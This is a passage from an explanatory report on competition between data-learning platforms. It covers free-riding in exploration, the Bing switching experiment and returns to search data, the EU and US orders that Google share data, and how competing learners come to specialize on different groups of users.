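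Economists call this *free-riding*. The platforms serve each user as well as they can, given what the other users are doing, but each user wants the others to do the exploring. This result also requires very attentive users, since the first person to leave the 5% platform gains only 0.006. Real people wouldn't notice that, so the example probably overstates how far testing would fall.

### The proof with a safe and a risky option

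Jagadeesan and colleagues prove their result for a problem with two options. The safe option has a known reward $s$. The risky option has an average reward of either $h > s$ or $l < s$, and its rewards are noisy, so users and platforms learn only gradually which average is the true one. An algorithm decides how much time to spend on the risky option, given the current probability $p$ that its average reward is $h$.

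The proof starts by reducing the problem to one about users' choices. If both platforms offer the same algorithm, they are in equilibrium exactly when no user would prefer a different one while everyone else keeps the original, because a platform could attract any user who did by offering that algorithm. The question is then how much people experiment when they choose for themselves and see each other's results. Bolton and Harris (1999) had studied this question in *Strategic Experimentation*.

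The mathematics is simplest when users count later rewards as much as early ones. Jagadeesan and colleagues restate a formula from Bolton and Harris's later work on this case. With the terms rearranged, user 1's expected loss, compared with knowing the truth from the start, is

$$\int G(p_0,p)\;\frac{p(h-s)+f_1(p)\,[s-m(p)]}{b+f_1(p)+\dots+f_N(p)}\;dp.$$

Here $f_i(p)$ is the share of time that user $i$ spends on the risky option at belief $p$, and $m(p) = ph+(1-p)l$ is that option's expected reward. The constant $b$ is the amount of information from outside, relative to what one full-time experimenter would produce. $G$ is a positive weight that depends on the starting belief $p_0$ but not on what users do.

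The numerator is what user 1 gives up at each belief, and it includes only her own experimenting. The denominator is the speed of learning, and it includes everyone's. Other people's experiments therefore reduce her loss at no cost to her. When the risky option looks worse than the safe one, she gains from experimenting only if

$$p(h-s) > [s-m(p)]\,(b + \text{the others' experimenting}),$$

so the more the others do, the less she wants to do herself. If users cooperated, they would all experiment whenever $Np(h-s) > [s-m(p)]\,b$.

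For example, suppose there are 10 users, a safe reward of 0.5, a risky reward of 1 or 0, and $b = 1$. If the users cooperated, they would all use the risky option full time as long as it had more than an 8% chance of being good. In equilibrium, they stop using it when that chance falls to 33%, and they use it full time only above 48%. At 40%, each user spends 11% of the time on it.

A lone user would also give up at 33%. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) confirms that the belief at which people stop experimenting in this kind of model doesn't depend on the number of people. Users in a group still do better than a lone user, because they learn from each other while they experiment.

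When users care more about early rewards, there is also a force that counters free-riding. Bolton and Harris show that people may experiment more today because good results would lead others to experiment sooner. This "encouragement effect" doesn't fully offset free-riding, and users still do worse in equilibrium than they could by cooperating.

When the platforms pool their data, users do no worse than the best a lone user could do, at least if both platforms offer the same algorithm and other people's data never make it worse. Any user could have the algorithm that is best for a lone user, and everyone else's data can only improve its results.

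In the version without discounting, both platforms offer the same algorithm in only one equilibrium, which is strictly better than the one-user optimum and strictly worse than the $N$-user optimum. Pooling therefore helps users if the market would otherwise have reached the worst equilibrium with separate data, and harms them if it would have reached the best. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that steering the market toward a good equilibrium would work better than pooling data, but they leave open how a regulator could do that.

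### Whether free-riding is inevitable

People seem to free-ride in practice. In *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), participants experimented in groups where everyone benefited from the results, and their behavior was consistent with strategic free-riding. It was also less orderly than the best equilibrium predicts. Participants changed course often, and some were "lonely pioneers" who experimented while others held back.

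Similar evidence about algorithms comes from *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025), which analyzes company tests of two recommendation algorithms that learn from the same data. When a greedy algorithm shares data with one that explores, its regret stays below a fixed limit however many users there are, while the exploring algorithm still incurs regret from its experiments. The greedy algorithm then wins the test even though it would do worse if the company used it for everyone. The paper also describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to some users. Users whose algorithm hadn't changed also began to consume more of it, because both algorithms learned from the same data. Users who compared two platforms with pooled data could be misled in the same way, and as they moved to the greedy one, both platforms would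 get worse.

However, the theoretical case for free-riding depends on how players can respond to each other. In Bolton and Harris's analysis, a player's choice depends only on the current belief about the risky option. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let players react to past behavior as well. If one player stops experimenting too early, the others can stop too, and the defector loses their data. When results arrive as gradually as they do in Bolton and Harris's model and players can adjust often enough, this threat supports a fully efficient equilibrium. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model rules out such threats because its algorithms also respond only to the current belief.

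Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a procedure that rewards exploration with access to data. In each round, participants first reveal which option they tried. Those who followed the agreed plan then exchange results, and anyone who skipped their share of the exploration is cut off. Following the procedure is an equilibrium, and with a standard bandit algorithm, the upper bound on each participant's regret falls in proportion to the number of participants.

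This suggests that platforms might explore more if they had to contribute to the pool to use it. But the procedure requires that everyone can verify what the others tried and how it turned out, which rival companies may not want to allow. Its participants also care about their own rewards, while platforms care about how many users they have, so the result doesn't directly apply to platforms.

### Why short-sighted users get greedy algorithms

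Aridor and colleagues found that both firms become greedy when every user takes the better offer. This is consistent with the claim that competition guarantees at least the one-user optimum, because users in their model care about a single visit, so the greedy algorithm is best for each of them.

The same thing happens in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model if users care only about the first round. The platforms make their first recommendations before they have any data, so $R(1)$ and $R(N)$ are equal. The range of possible outcomes then shrinks to a single point, where each user gets exactly what she asks for.

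The two papers reach different conclusions because Jagadeesan and colleagues measure how well a platform serves each user by that user's own standard, while Aridor and colleagues also count what later users lose when nobody explores. By the second measure, short-sighted users are badly served as a group even though none of them would choose differently. Free-riding under pooled data is much the same problem, except that those who avoid exploring and those who lose from it use the platforms at the same time.

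### What changes if users can switch

Unlike real users of search engines, users in the model can't switch platforms whenever they like. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that with pooled data, the same equilibria would remain if users could see the shared data and choose again in each round, as long as platforms could also offer any mixture of their algorithms. With separate data, the answer depends on what users know about a platform they haven't been using, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

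Users might stay on a mediocre platform even when they can switch. Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga (2021), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, study services that become more valuable as more people use them, though not learning algorithms. Users get occasional chances to move to a new platform, and each may prefer to wait until others have moved. They may therefore all stay where they are, even when all of them would be better off on the new platform. More chances to move strengthen the established platform, presumably because users lose less by waiting when another chance will come soon. A similar problem seems plausible for platforms that learn from their users, since the first people to use a new search engine get its worst results.

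Two later papers let users choose a platform more than once, but neither settles the question. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), users weigh a fixed favorite platform against quality, and a parameter sets how much the favorite counts. At one extreme they ignore quality, and at the other they always use the platform that predicts best for them. This captures habit better than a single permanent choice does, but the platforms learn from whoever chooses them and don't pick algorithms strategically.

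*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* models users who each have a software agent that compares several platforms for every request. The platforms have fixed catalogs and compete by exaggerating how relevant their items are. If the agents don't track past exaggeration, every platform claiming a perfect match is an equilibrium, and the agents then choose at random. Agents that track it can correct for it, but they learn about a platform only by using it, so the number of requests they need grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

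In one example from the paper, a user's original platform is worth 0.5 per request, one alternative is worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing, but all of them claim to be perfect. With 20 platforms, the user averages at most 0.15 over the first 10 requests, well below the 0.5 she would have averaged by staying with her original platform. In a simulated market built from Amazon data, keeping track of exaggeration helped users, but they still did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform.

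## Web search and the advantage of having more user data

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches and learns from every click. Its dominance seems to fit Aridor and colleagues' simulations, in which a head start in data and reputation was often enough to win a market. But Google might also be ahead because its technology is better, or because most browsers and phones come with Google already set up. If rivals lack data, a government can help users by making Google share its own, but sharing would achieve little if rivals already offer good results and nobody tries them.

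### How data can tip a market

In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) model two firms that repeatedly decide how much to invest in innovation. User data lower the cost of improving quality, so improvements cost less for the firm with more users.

Suppose two equally competent search engines could each earn an extra $1.2 million by fixing a batch of bad search results. The engine with 60% of users can make the fix for $1 million. Its rival, with 40%, sees fewer clicks and has to hire more people to judge results, so it would pay $1.5 million. Only the larger engine makes the fix. If its share then rises to 70%, the next batch might cost it $0.86 million and its rival $2 million, which widens the gap between them.

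Economists say that a market "tips" when a process like this pushes it toward monopoly. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that tipping happens under very mild conditions, and that afterward neither firm has much reason to innovate. The smaller firm would have to spend too much to catch up, and the larger one has few users left to win and little fear of losing those it has. Users in this model are therefore hurt mainly by the lack of innovation. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, everyone also ends up on one platform when the platforms don't share data, but each platform commits to an algorithm at the start, so investment can't fall later.

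*Competing with Big Data* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, adds that competitors can avoid tipping by sharing their user information. It also describes a "domino effect", in which a firm that dominates one market uses its position to take over a connected one.

### Learning across users and learning about one user

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. Across-user learning occurs when clicks on a plumber's website move it up the search results for everyone in town. Within-user learning occurs when a phone keyboard learns the names its owner types.

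Across-user learning makes the larger firm's product better for everyone, including people who have never used it. Within-user learning makes existing customers harder to lure away, because a rival starts out knowing nothing about them. But it doesn't improve the product for new customers, so a rival with a slightly better product could win all of them, however many customers the firm already has.

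This is partly why Hagiu and Wright argue in their policy article *Data-enabled learning* that learning from data doesn't necessarily create network effects, where each user benefits from others joining. When it does, they think the effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. A search engine with few users still returns results, but a telephone network is useless to its only user.

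The advantage a firm gets from data also depends on how quickly its product improves as data accumulate. If search results stop improving after a million searches, an engine with two million searches is as good as one with two billion. The advantage depends on customers' beliefs too, because people who expect a firm to fall behind have less reason to join it.

Hagiu and Wright are more skeptical of data sharing than Prüfer and Schottmüller. They warn that forcing an established firm to share its data can hurt customers overall. For example, suppose the data from a new customer would earn a firm $5 in later profits. Two firms competing for her would each be willing to offer a discount of up to $5. If the winner has to share the data with the loser, the data no longer give it an advantage, and neither firm has a reason to offer the discount.

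This objection seems weaker for web search, where users pay nothing, although Microsoft gives people small rewards for searching on Bing. A more basic limit is that sharing anonymous data only helps with across-user learning, since a rival that receives millions of searches without names still can't tell what any one person likes.

### Paying people to use Bing

The best evidence on why Google's share is so large comes from a field experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In spring 2024 they recruited desktop users in the United States and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was 1,461 people, nearly all of them Google users. The researchers assigned these at random to several groups, apart from a small control group:

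- The *active choice* group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and the survey walked them through setting it.
- The *switch bonus* group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to make an active choice, with no payment attached.
- The *default change* group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days. After that, nobody reminded them to switch back.

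Only 1.2% of people in the active choice group left Google. Many more would have left if Google kept its users only because switching is a nuisance, so most Google users evidently prefer Google, or at least think they do.

Many Google users hardly care which search engine they use. Offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31%, and offering $10 raised it to 64%. Offering $25 raised it only to 74%, so a sizable minority strongly prefers Google.

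Trying Bing also changed some people's minds. Of those who switched for the bonus, 33% chose to stay with Bing when the payments ended. In an exit survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The few Bing users in the sample showed no such effect when they tried Google, probably because they already knew how good Google was.

In the default change group, inattention kept some people on Bing. Of the people who accepted the offer, 46% were still using Bing two months later, although they were free to leave after two days. Some had come to like it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

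Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of how people choose a search engine. They estimate that switching costs users less than a cent, but that 34% of users never reconsider their default. Google handles 89% of US desktop searches made on either Google or Bing. That share would be 76% if everyone paid attention and knew how good both engines were. Most of the difference comes from people underestimating Bing. Correcting those beliefs alone would lower Google's share by 9 points, whereas making everyone choose without changing their beliefs would slightly raise it.

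Making everyone choose a search engine would leave users better off even though it would make the market very slightly more concentrated. The average benefit would be about $5.50 a year per user, but nearly all of it would go to people using Microsoft's Edge browser, because Edge comes with Bing as its default and some of its users would much rather have Google.

The sample was younger and better educated than the US population, and the experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, so the team's ties didn't obviously favor either company.

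### How much users respond to quality

In the data feedback loop, having more users improves a search engine's quality, and better quality attracts more users. To test whether quality attracts users, Allcott and colleagues secretly made Bing's results worse for half the people in the $10 group. The browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every page, putting the best ones at the bottom.

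People noticed and gave Bing lower ratings for relevance and overall quality. But Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. In a sample of this size, that is too small to distinguish from zero, though the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. The US court that ruled against Google in 2024 described similar evidence from Google's own experiments, which indicated that a significant drop in quality wouldn't cost the company significant revenue.

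Search users therefore behave very differently from the HardMax rule, under which everyone leaves as soon as a rival looks slightly better. This lets a search engine explore by testing new results on some of its users without setting off a death spiral. But it also weakens the usual argument for competition, because a firm that loses few users when its results get worse will gain few when they improve.

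### How much more data improve the results

To measure the first link, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to follow 43,991 search terms for a year as searches accumulated. Bing had no record of these terms from the previous year. Comparing common searches with rare ones wouldn't have isolated the effect of data, because common searches are often easier. Someone who types "facebook.com" wants Facebook, and a search engine hardly needs data to work that out. The researchers measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result.

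Click-through rates tend to fall over the life of a search term for reasons unrelated to quality. When a news story breaks, for instance, people click to read about it, but later they may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that they could attribute to a change in the top result. They assumed that extra data affect clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

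They then fitted a curve for the click-through rate $r$ after $n$ searches for the same term:

$$r(n) = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the click-through rate at the start, $\beta$ is the value of more data, and $\theta$ is how quickly that value diminishes. At $\theta = 0$, every search helps as much as the one before. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the curve becomes logarithmic, so every doubling of the data helps equally. The estimates are $\alpha = 0.181$, $\beta = 0.0056$ and $\theta = 0.95$, which makes the curve close to logarithmic.

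On this curve, going from 1 search to 10 raises the click-through rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 2 points, but takes 9,000 additional searches rather than 9.

This helps explain why people disagree about returns to data. Google has long argued that these returns diminish quickly, and Hal Varian, then its chief economist, made that case in 2015. He was right that one more search is worth very little to an engine that already has thousands. Regulators worry about a rival with a tenth of the data. On a logarithmic curve, that rival stays just as far behind at any scale, because the gap depends only on the ratio of the two firms' data.

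Based on the curve, Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate only slightly, from 23.5% to 24.8%.

They compare their curve with two earlier studies. He et al. (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 points, compared with 1.5 on the curve. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points from 1 search to 5,000, compared with 6.1 on the curve. The three studies agree fairly well that more data brings modest gains.

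Rare searches are the best argument against Google's position. Over 12 months, 38.7% of all searches on Bing were for terms that people had entered fewer than 100 times. A search engine can handle billions of searches and still have little data on any of these terms. The estimates come from new search terms, so they are most reliable for rare searches and less reliable for popular ones, where the researchers had to extrapolate.

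The main estimates also leave out what a search engine learns about one search term from clicks on results for a similar one, though the findings barely changed when the researchers included this. Clicks are an imperfect measure of quality, because users may not click on anything when the results page itself answers their question.

### Whether the loop ends the rivalry

Because both links in the data feedback loop are weak, the loop as a whole is weak. Allcott and colleagues simulated various changes to the market, first holding the quality of results fixed and then letting it depend on the amount of data. The feedback made the effects on market share only about 1% larger. At least between Google and Bing, the loop doesn't seem to be what keeps the leader ahead.

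Access to Google's data could matter much more for a newcomer. In the fitted curve, a search term with no history has a click-through rate of 18.1%. An engine with Bing's technology but no click data of its own would therefore gain up to 6.7 percentage points from Google's data, about five times as much as Bing would. This is a rough calculation, since a real newcomer would also lack much of Bing's technology, but it suggests that studying the second-largest firm understates how much data matter to the smallest ones.

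The result also doesn't refute Prüfer and Schottmüller. In their model, data lead to tipping by changing how much firms invest, but Allcott and colleagues hold everything about the two engines fixed except the click data. Google's technology may be better because its large user base made two decades of investment worthwhile. The feedback loop could be weak from month to month and still have helped decide who won the market.

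### The European order

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a law on very large platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data on searches, rankings, clicks and views. Google must offer fair terms and anonymize its users' personal data.

Google's first attempt to comply, in March 2024, attracted almost no customers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google released the data once a quarter, and that they were 4.5 months old on average when a buyer received them. A search term appeared only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed that exact text in the previous 13 months. The European Commission found that Google's method removed 90% to 100% of distinct search terms. Buyers therefore got data mainly on popular searches, which they already knew the most about.

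On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a binding decision on what data Google has to share. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, gives the main terms. Google can hold data back for at least seven days, but any longer delay must not exceed the delay in its own systems, as far as is technically feasible. Rivals can have access for up to five years. The price normally covers the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, not the value of the data.

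The new rules protect privacy while keeping more of the rare searches. Google must delete unusually long searches and those that contain rare terms, such as full names or street addresses. It must also ensure that every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, type of device and language, but the people in a group don't all need to have made the same search. A search for "purple kitchen tap leaking" could stay in the data even if only one person ever made it, because each of the words is common.

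The same feature creates a privacy risk. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal analysis, notes that a search made up of common words can still be unique. In 2006, journalists identified individual AOL users from supposedly anonymous logs by reading their searches in sequence. To guard against this, the decision lets Google link at most three searches by the same person and requires rivals to keep the data in a separate system. These limits make the data safer but also rule out most learning about individual users.

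AI chatbots that can search the web qualify for the data on the same terms as search engines. An applicant must have offered search in the EU for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million. It must also have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass an independent audit. Chatbot companies can use the data to improve how their products find and rank web pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models. Nobody may use the data to copy Google's results wholesale.

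These conditions keep out shell companies but also exclude some of the firms that would gain the most. The Wolters Kluwer analysis objects that a technically excellent newcomer with little money can't get access. It also points out that Google earns almost nothing from sharing at cost, so it has a strong incentive to delay or to make the data less useful.

Free-riding seems less of a danger in web search than in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, where it undermined exploration when two platforms pooled their data. Google's rivals can learn from its experiments, but only after a delay and with part of the data missing.

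Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes. It appealed in late September 2026. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection that it would have to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Google also asked the court to suspend the order while the appeal is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

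### The American order

In *United States v. Google*, a federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" some of the data from its search index (its catalog of the web) and some on how users interact with results. The order doesn't cover data on ads.

To qualify, a company has to meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search. Chatbot companies can qualify, as can traditional search engines. Unlike the European decision, the American order also covers default search engines. It ended Google's exclusive contracts but let the company keep paying Apple and others to make Google the default.

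The government and Google have both appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. They jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

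Google and the government also disagree about how to carry out the order. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google accuses the government of demanding measures that go beyond what the judge intended.

### What the remedies would probably achieve

Allcott and colleagues simulated several remedies for US desktop search. The table shows their results with the data feedback loop included. The last column shows the average change in user welfare, in dollars per person per year.

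| Change to the market | Google's share | Change in user welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Google shares its click and search data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | –$72.91 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.2% | +$0.06 |

Sharing data does almost nothing in this simulation. It makes Bing slightly better, but people who never use Bing don't find out, and those who use it barely respond. Even if everyone paid attention and knew how good both engines were, sharing would take only another 0.1 percentage points off Google's share. The researchers call this part of their work speculative because their estimate of the returns to data rests on strong assumptions. They also repeated the simulation with the largest response to quality consistent with their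 experiment, and the effects of sharing were still minor.

Making Bing the default has by far the largest effect on market share, and it hurts users. About a third of them would never switch back, including many who strongly prefer Google. The size of their loss is uncertain because the experiment never offered anyone more than $25, and the researchers assumed that nobody's preference for Google was worth more than that over two weeks. If the assumed limit is $50 instead, the estimated loss rises to about $110 per person per year.

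They present this simulation as an approximation of a ban on Google's payments for default status, which is close to what the US government is asking the appeals court for. But the comparison is loose, because Google owns Chrome and doesn't have to pay to be the default there. A ban on payments alone wouldn't change the default for most of the desktop users in the study. It would matter more on iPhones, which the study doesn't cover, though Apple might keep Google as the default anyway.

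The most promising remedy in the table makes people try Bing for two weeks and then lets them choose. It cuts Google's share by 15 percentage points without making the average user worse off. Neither the American order nor the European decision includes anything like it, and regulators might struggle to justify giving people a search engine that most of them don't want, even briefly.

The evidence suggests that neither data-sharing order will change much for Bing. Small search engines could improve more, especially on rare searches. The European decision looks better suited to helping them than Google's earlier offer, because it keeps many of the rare searches that Google used to remove. But a small engine with better results still needs people to try it, and neither order does much to encourage that.

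Chatbots may be the exception, because the company behind a chatbot decides which search system it uses. That company can compare systems on thousands of test questions, so it is likely to respond to a difference in quality that an individual user would never notice. If its chatbot already has millions of users, the company also doesn't need to persuade anyone to try a new search engine. The data could therefore make more difference to chatbots than to the search engines for which lawmakers originally wrote the rule. One reason the Commission gives for including chatbots is that it wants to stop Google's advantage in search from extending to Google's own chatbots, which is much like the domino effect that Prüfer and Schottmüller describe.

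## Services that learn only from the users who choose them

The evidence from web search is mostly about how much data a service has. Whose data it has also matters, because people want different things and a service learns only from the people who choose it. In *specialization*, a service that starts out slightly better for one kind of user attracts more of those users and gets even better at serving them, but learns little about anyone else.

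### A market with three kinds of listener

Suppose a music service plays the same mix to everyone, and its only setting is how many of every ten pieces are classical. Pop fans (40% of listeners) want none, mixed listeners (40%) want one, and classical fans (20%) want all ten. Each listener's loss is the squared difference between the number they want and the number they get, so a service that minimizes its users' average loss sets the number to the average of what they want.

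A single service settles at 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4. The average loss is 14.64, and classical fans bear most of it.

Now a second service enters, and everyone goes to whichever suits them better. The classical fans end up with one service, which plays only classical music. Everyone else ends up with the other, which settles at 0.5. The average loss falls to 0.2, and all three groups are better off.

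As in the jazz and metal example, though, each service is worse for the whole population than the single service was. The average loss would be 18.25 if everyone used the pop service and 72.4 if everyone used the classical one.

The gain also depends on people being able to switch services. Suppose a tenth of the pop fans stay with the classical service out of habit, perhaps because it came with their phone. They pull its setting down to 8.33, which hurts the classical fans a little. The pop fans who stay have a loss of 69.4, compared with 5.76 under the single service.

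| Market | Pop fans' loss | Mixed listeners' loss | Classical fans' loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 5.76 | 1.96 | 57.76 | 14.64 |
| Two services, everyone free to move | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two services, a tenth of pop fans stay out of habit | 0.28 (69.4 for those who stay) | 0.22 | 2.78 | 3.52 |

The average in the last row is still far below 14.64. With plenty of data, two services can't do worse on average than one, however people divide themselves between them, because each could choose 2.4 and give its users exactly what the single service gave them. A service chooses something else only if that lowers its own users' average loss. Some people can still do much worse than the average.

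### Why markets split

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, analyze this process for any number of groups and learners. Group $i$ makes up a share $\beta_i$ of the population and gives a share $\alpha_{ij}$ of its use to learner $j$. If $R_i(\theta_j)$ is the group's average loss under that learner's settings $\theta_j$, the total loss is

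$$\sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j).$$

Without planning ahead, groups gradually shift toward learners that serve them better, and each learner adjusts its settings to suit its current users. Both kinds of move lower the same total. An outcome is stable, meaning that the market stays near it after a small disturbance, only if no small change would lower the total further.

Dean and colleagues prove that in almost every stable outcome, which they call "segmented", all members of each group use the same learner. Suppose two identical music services both play 2.4 classical pieces in ten, and each has half of every group. This is an equilibrium. But if a few extra classical fans join one service, it starts to play slightly more classical music. That makes it the better choice for all the other classical fans and the worse choice for pop fans, so the difference between the services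 keeps growing.

The proof uses the shape of the total loss, which for fixed settings is a straight-line function of the groups' shares. If the learners always choose the best settings for the current shares, the total is the lowest of many such functions, so its graph bends like an arch and is lowest at its ends, where every share is 0 or 1. The one exception is a group split between learners that are all already ideal for it. Dean and colleagues consider this fragile, because small changes in how well each learner suits each group can disrupt the split.

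They also simulated the process with California census data, with learners predicting how long people take to get to work. The population was divided into six racial groups, ranging from 1.2% to 61% of the total. Three learners started with nearly equal shares of every group, and the market became segmented. The commuter data were real, but the researchers simulated how the groups chose between learners.

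The theorems assume that learners have unlimited data and adjust to whole groups at once. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024), learners instead adjust after each user, and some users choose at random. The market still settles at a point where small changes in the services' settings wouldn't lower users' average loss. In the music example, if 10% of listeners choose at random, the services settle at about 0.62 and 8.35 instead of 0.5 and 10. Those listeners often get music they dislike, but they give each service some data about everyone. With that data, the average loss if everyone had to use the classical service would be 50 instead of 72.4.

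### Stable outcomes can still be bad

The outcome with the lowest possible total loss is stable under mild assumptions, so a market that reaches it will stay there. But other outcomes can be stable too. Suppose that pop fans and mixed listeners each make up 48% of the population and classical fans only 4%. The best outcome again has services at 0.5 and 10, with an average loss of 0.24. But the pop fans could instead have one service to themselves, at 0, while the mixed listeners share the other with the classical fans, at 1.69. Neither of the groups sharing a service would switch, because 1.69 is closer than 0 to what each wants. The average loss is 2.99, about 12 times the minimum, and almost all of it falls on the classical fans. Dean and colleagues give a similar example in which the gap can be arbitrarily large.

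Finding the best way to divide users among services is the same problem as *k-means clustering*, which is sorting data points into a fixed number of groups so that each point is close to the center of its group. This problem is hard to solve exactly in general, so there is little reason to expect a market to solve it by small adjustments.

Where the learners start makes a big difference. *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, 2023) proposes a way to choose good starting points by first collecting data from a few well-chosen users. The total loss is then at most the best possible loss times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of services. This method would suit a company that runs several models for different customers, but rival companies have no obvious reason to coordinate where they start.

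Adding learners usually helps on average. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups of users, starting with two learners. Whenever the market settled, they split a randomly chosen learner into two copies, each with half of its users. The total loss fell as the number of learners grew, but some groups ended up worse off. For example, suppose a third of listeners want no classical music, a third want five classical pieces in ten, and a third want only classical music. A single service plays five in ten, which suits the middle group exactly. With two services, the middle group shares a service with one of the others, and its loss rises from 0 to 6.25, even though the average loss across all listeners falls from 16.7 to 4.2.

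### Specialization in prediction tasks

Ginart and colleagues tested the same feedback with standard machine-learning methods. Each predictor started with a small random sample and then learned only from the users who picked it. The tasks, drawn from three public datasets, were to recognize hand postures, predict people's income from census records and identify clothing in pictures. The researchers varied $\alpha$, which measures how well informed users are.

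When users chose at random, all the predictors were good at roughly the same things, but they specialized as users became better informed. In one experiment, four small neural networks competed to recognize five hand postures. One became good at "stop", one at fists and one at fingers, while the fourth was split between "point" and "grab". Each was poor at the other postures. In the income task, with eight predictors, one came to work better for men and another for women. All of them used the same learning method and differed only in their first few examples. The predictors specialized without any strategy, whereas the platforms in *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) pick their models strategically to win market share.

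The first few examples mattered so much partly because there were so few, with three per predictor in the posture and income tasks and 100 in the clothing task. Real companies usually start with more, which should weaken the effect. Ginart and colleagues' theorems suggest that the size of this reduction depends on the method. For nearest-neighbor predictors, which copy the answer from the most similar past user, the penalty the researchers can prove shrinks very fast as the starting sample grows.

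For linear regression, the penalty can persist. If users always pick the most accurate prediction, there are populations in which $k$ rivals have an average error at least $2k/(k+1)$ times that of a single learner, which is 1.33 times for two rivals and close to 2 for many. This can happen even when one straight line is the right model for everyone. People with unusually high outcomes pick the learner whose predictions are too high, and the data it gets from them seem to confirm its mistake.

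These are worst cases for perfectly informed users. If users are only partly informed, the theorem guarantees a penalty of only 0.014% with one starting example, and a smaller one with more examples. So the experiments are better evidence than the theorems that specialization matters for realistic users.

### How many rivals are best

Users in these experiments often did best with an intermediate number of predictors. In the posture task with nearest-neighbor predictors, the best number was 16. Having fewer predictors gave users less choice, while having more left each predictor with too little data, because the total number of users stayed the same.

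Ginart and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a numerical example. A single predictor is right for 90% of users. Two rivals, each with half the data, are each right for 85%. With very many rivals, each has little more than its starting data and is right for only 55%. Suppose their errors are independent and $\alpha = 1.5$, so a user who faces one right and one wrong predictor picks the right one 82% of the time.

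In this example, two predictors are both right for 72.25% of users, and exactly one is right for 25.5%. When only one is right, users pick it 82% of the time, so they get a correct prediction 0.7225 + 0.255 × 0.82 = 93% of the time, compared with 90% from a single predictor. With very many predictors, about 55% of them are right for any given user, and the user picks one of those 85% of the time, which is worse than with one or two predictors.

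If $\alpha$ is below about 0.8, users are so poorly informed that a single predictor is better than two. If it is above about 2, even a huge number of weak predictors is better than one, because users are good at finding the ones that are right. The best number of predictors is guaranteed to be finite and greater than one only when $\alpha$ is between these values.

The number 16 is of limited use to regulators because the simulation had only 2,000 users. The best number is presumably higher in a larger market, where each predictor still gets plenty of data. The general pattern seems more robust, since it also appeared in a 200,000-round simulation of recommendation services, where people returned repeatedly and chose services based on the quality of past recommendations.

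### When unhappy users leave

Most of these models assume that everyone uses some service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a single learner whose users can quit. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu(R_k)$ is the share of its users who stay and $b_k$ is the number who newly join. The share who stay falls as the loss rises. The learner retrains on whoever is left, so a group that shrinks has less influence, gets worse service and shrinks further.

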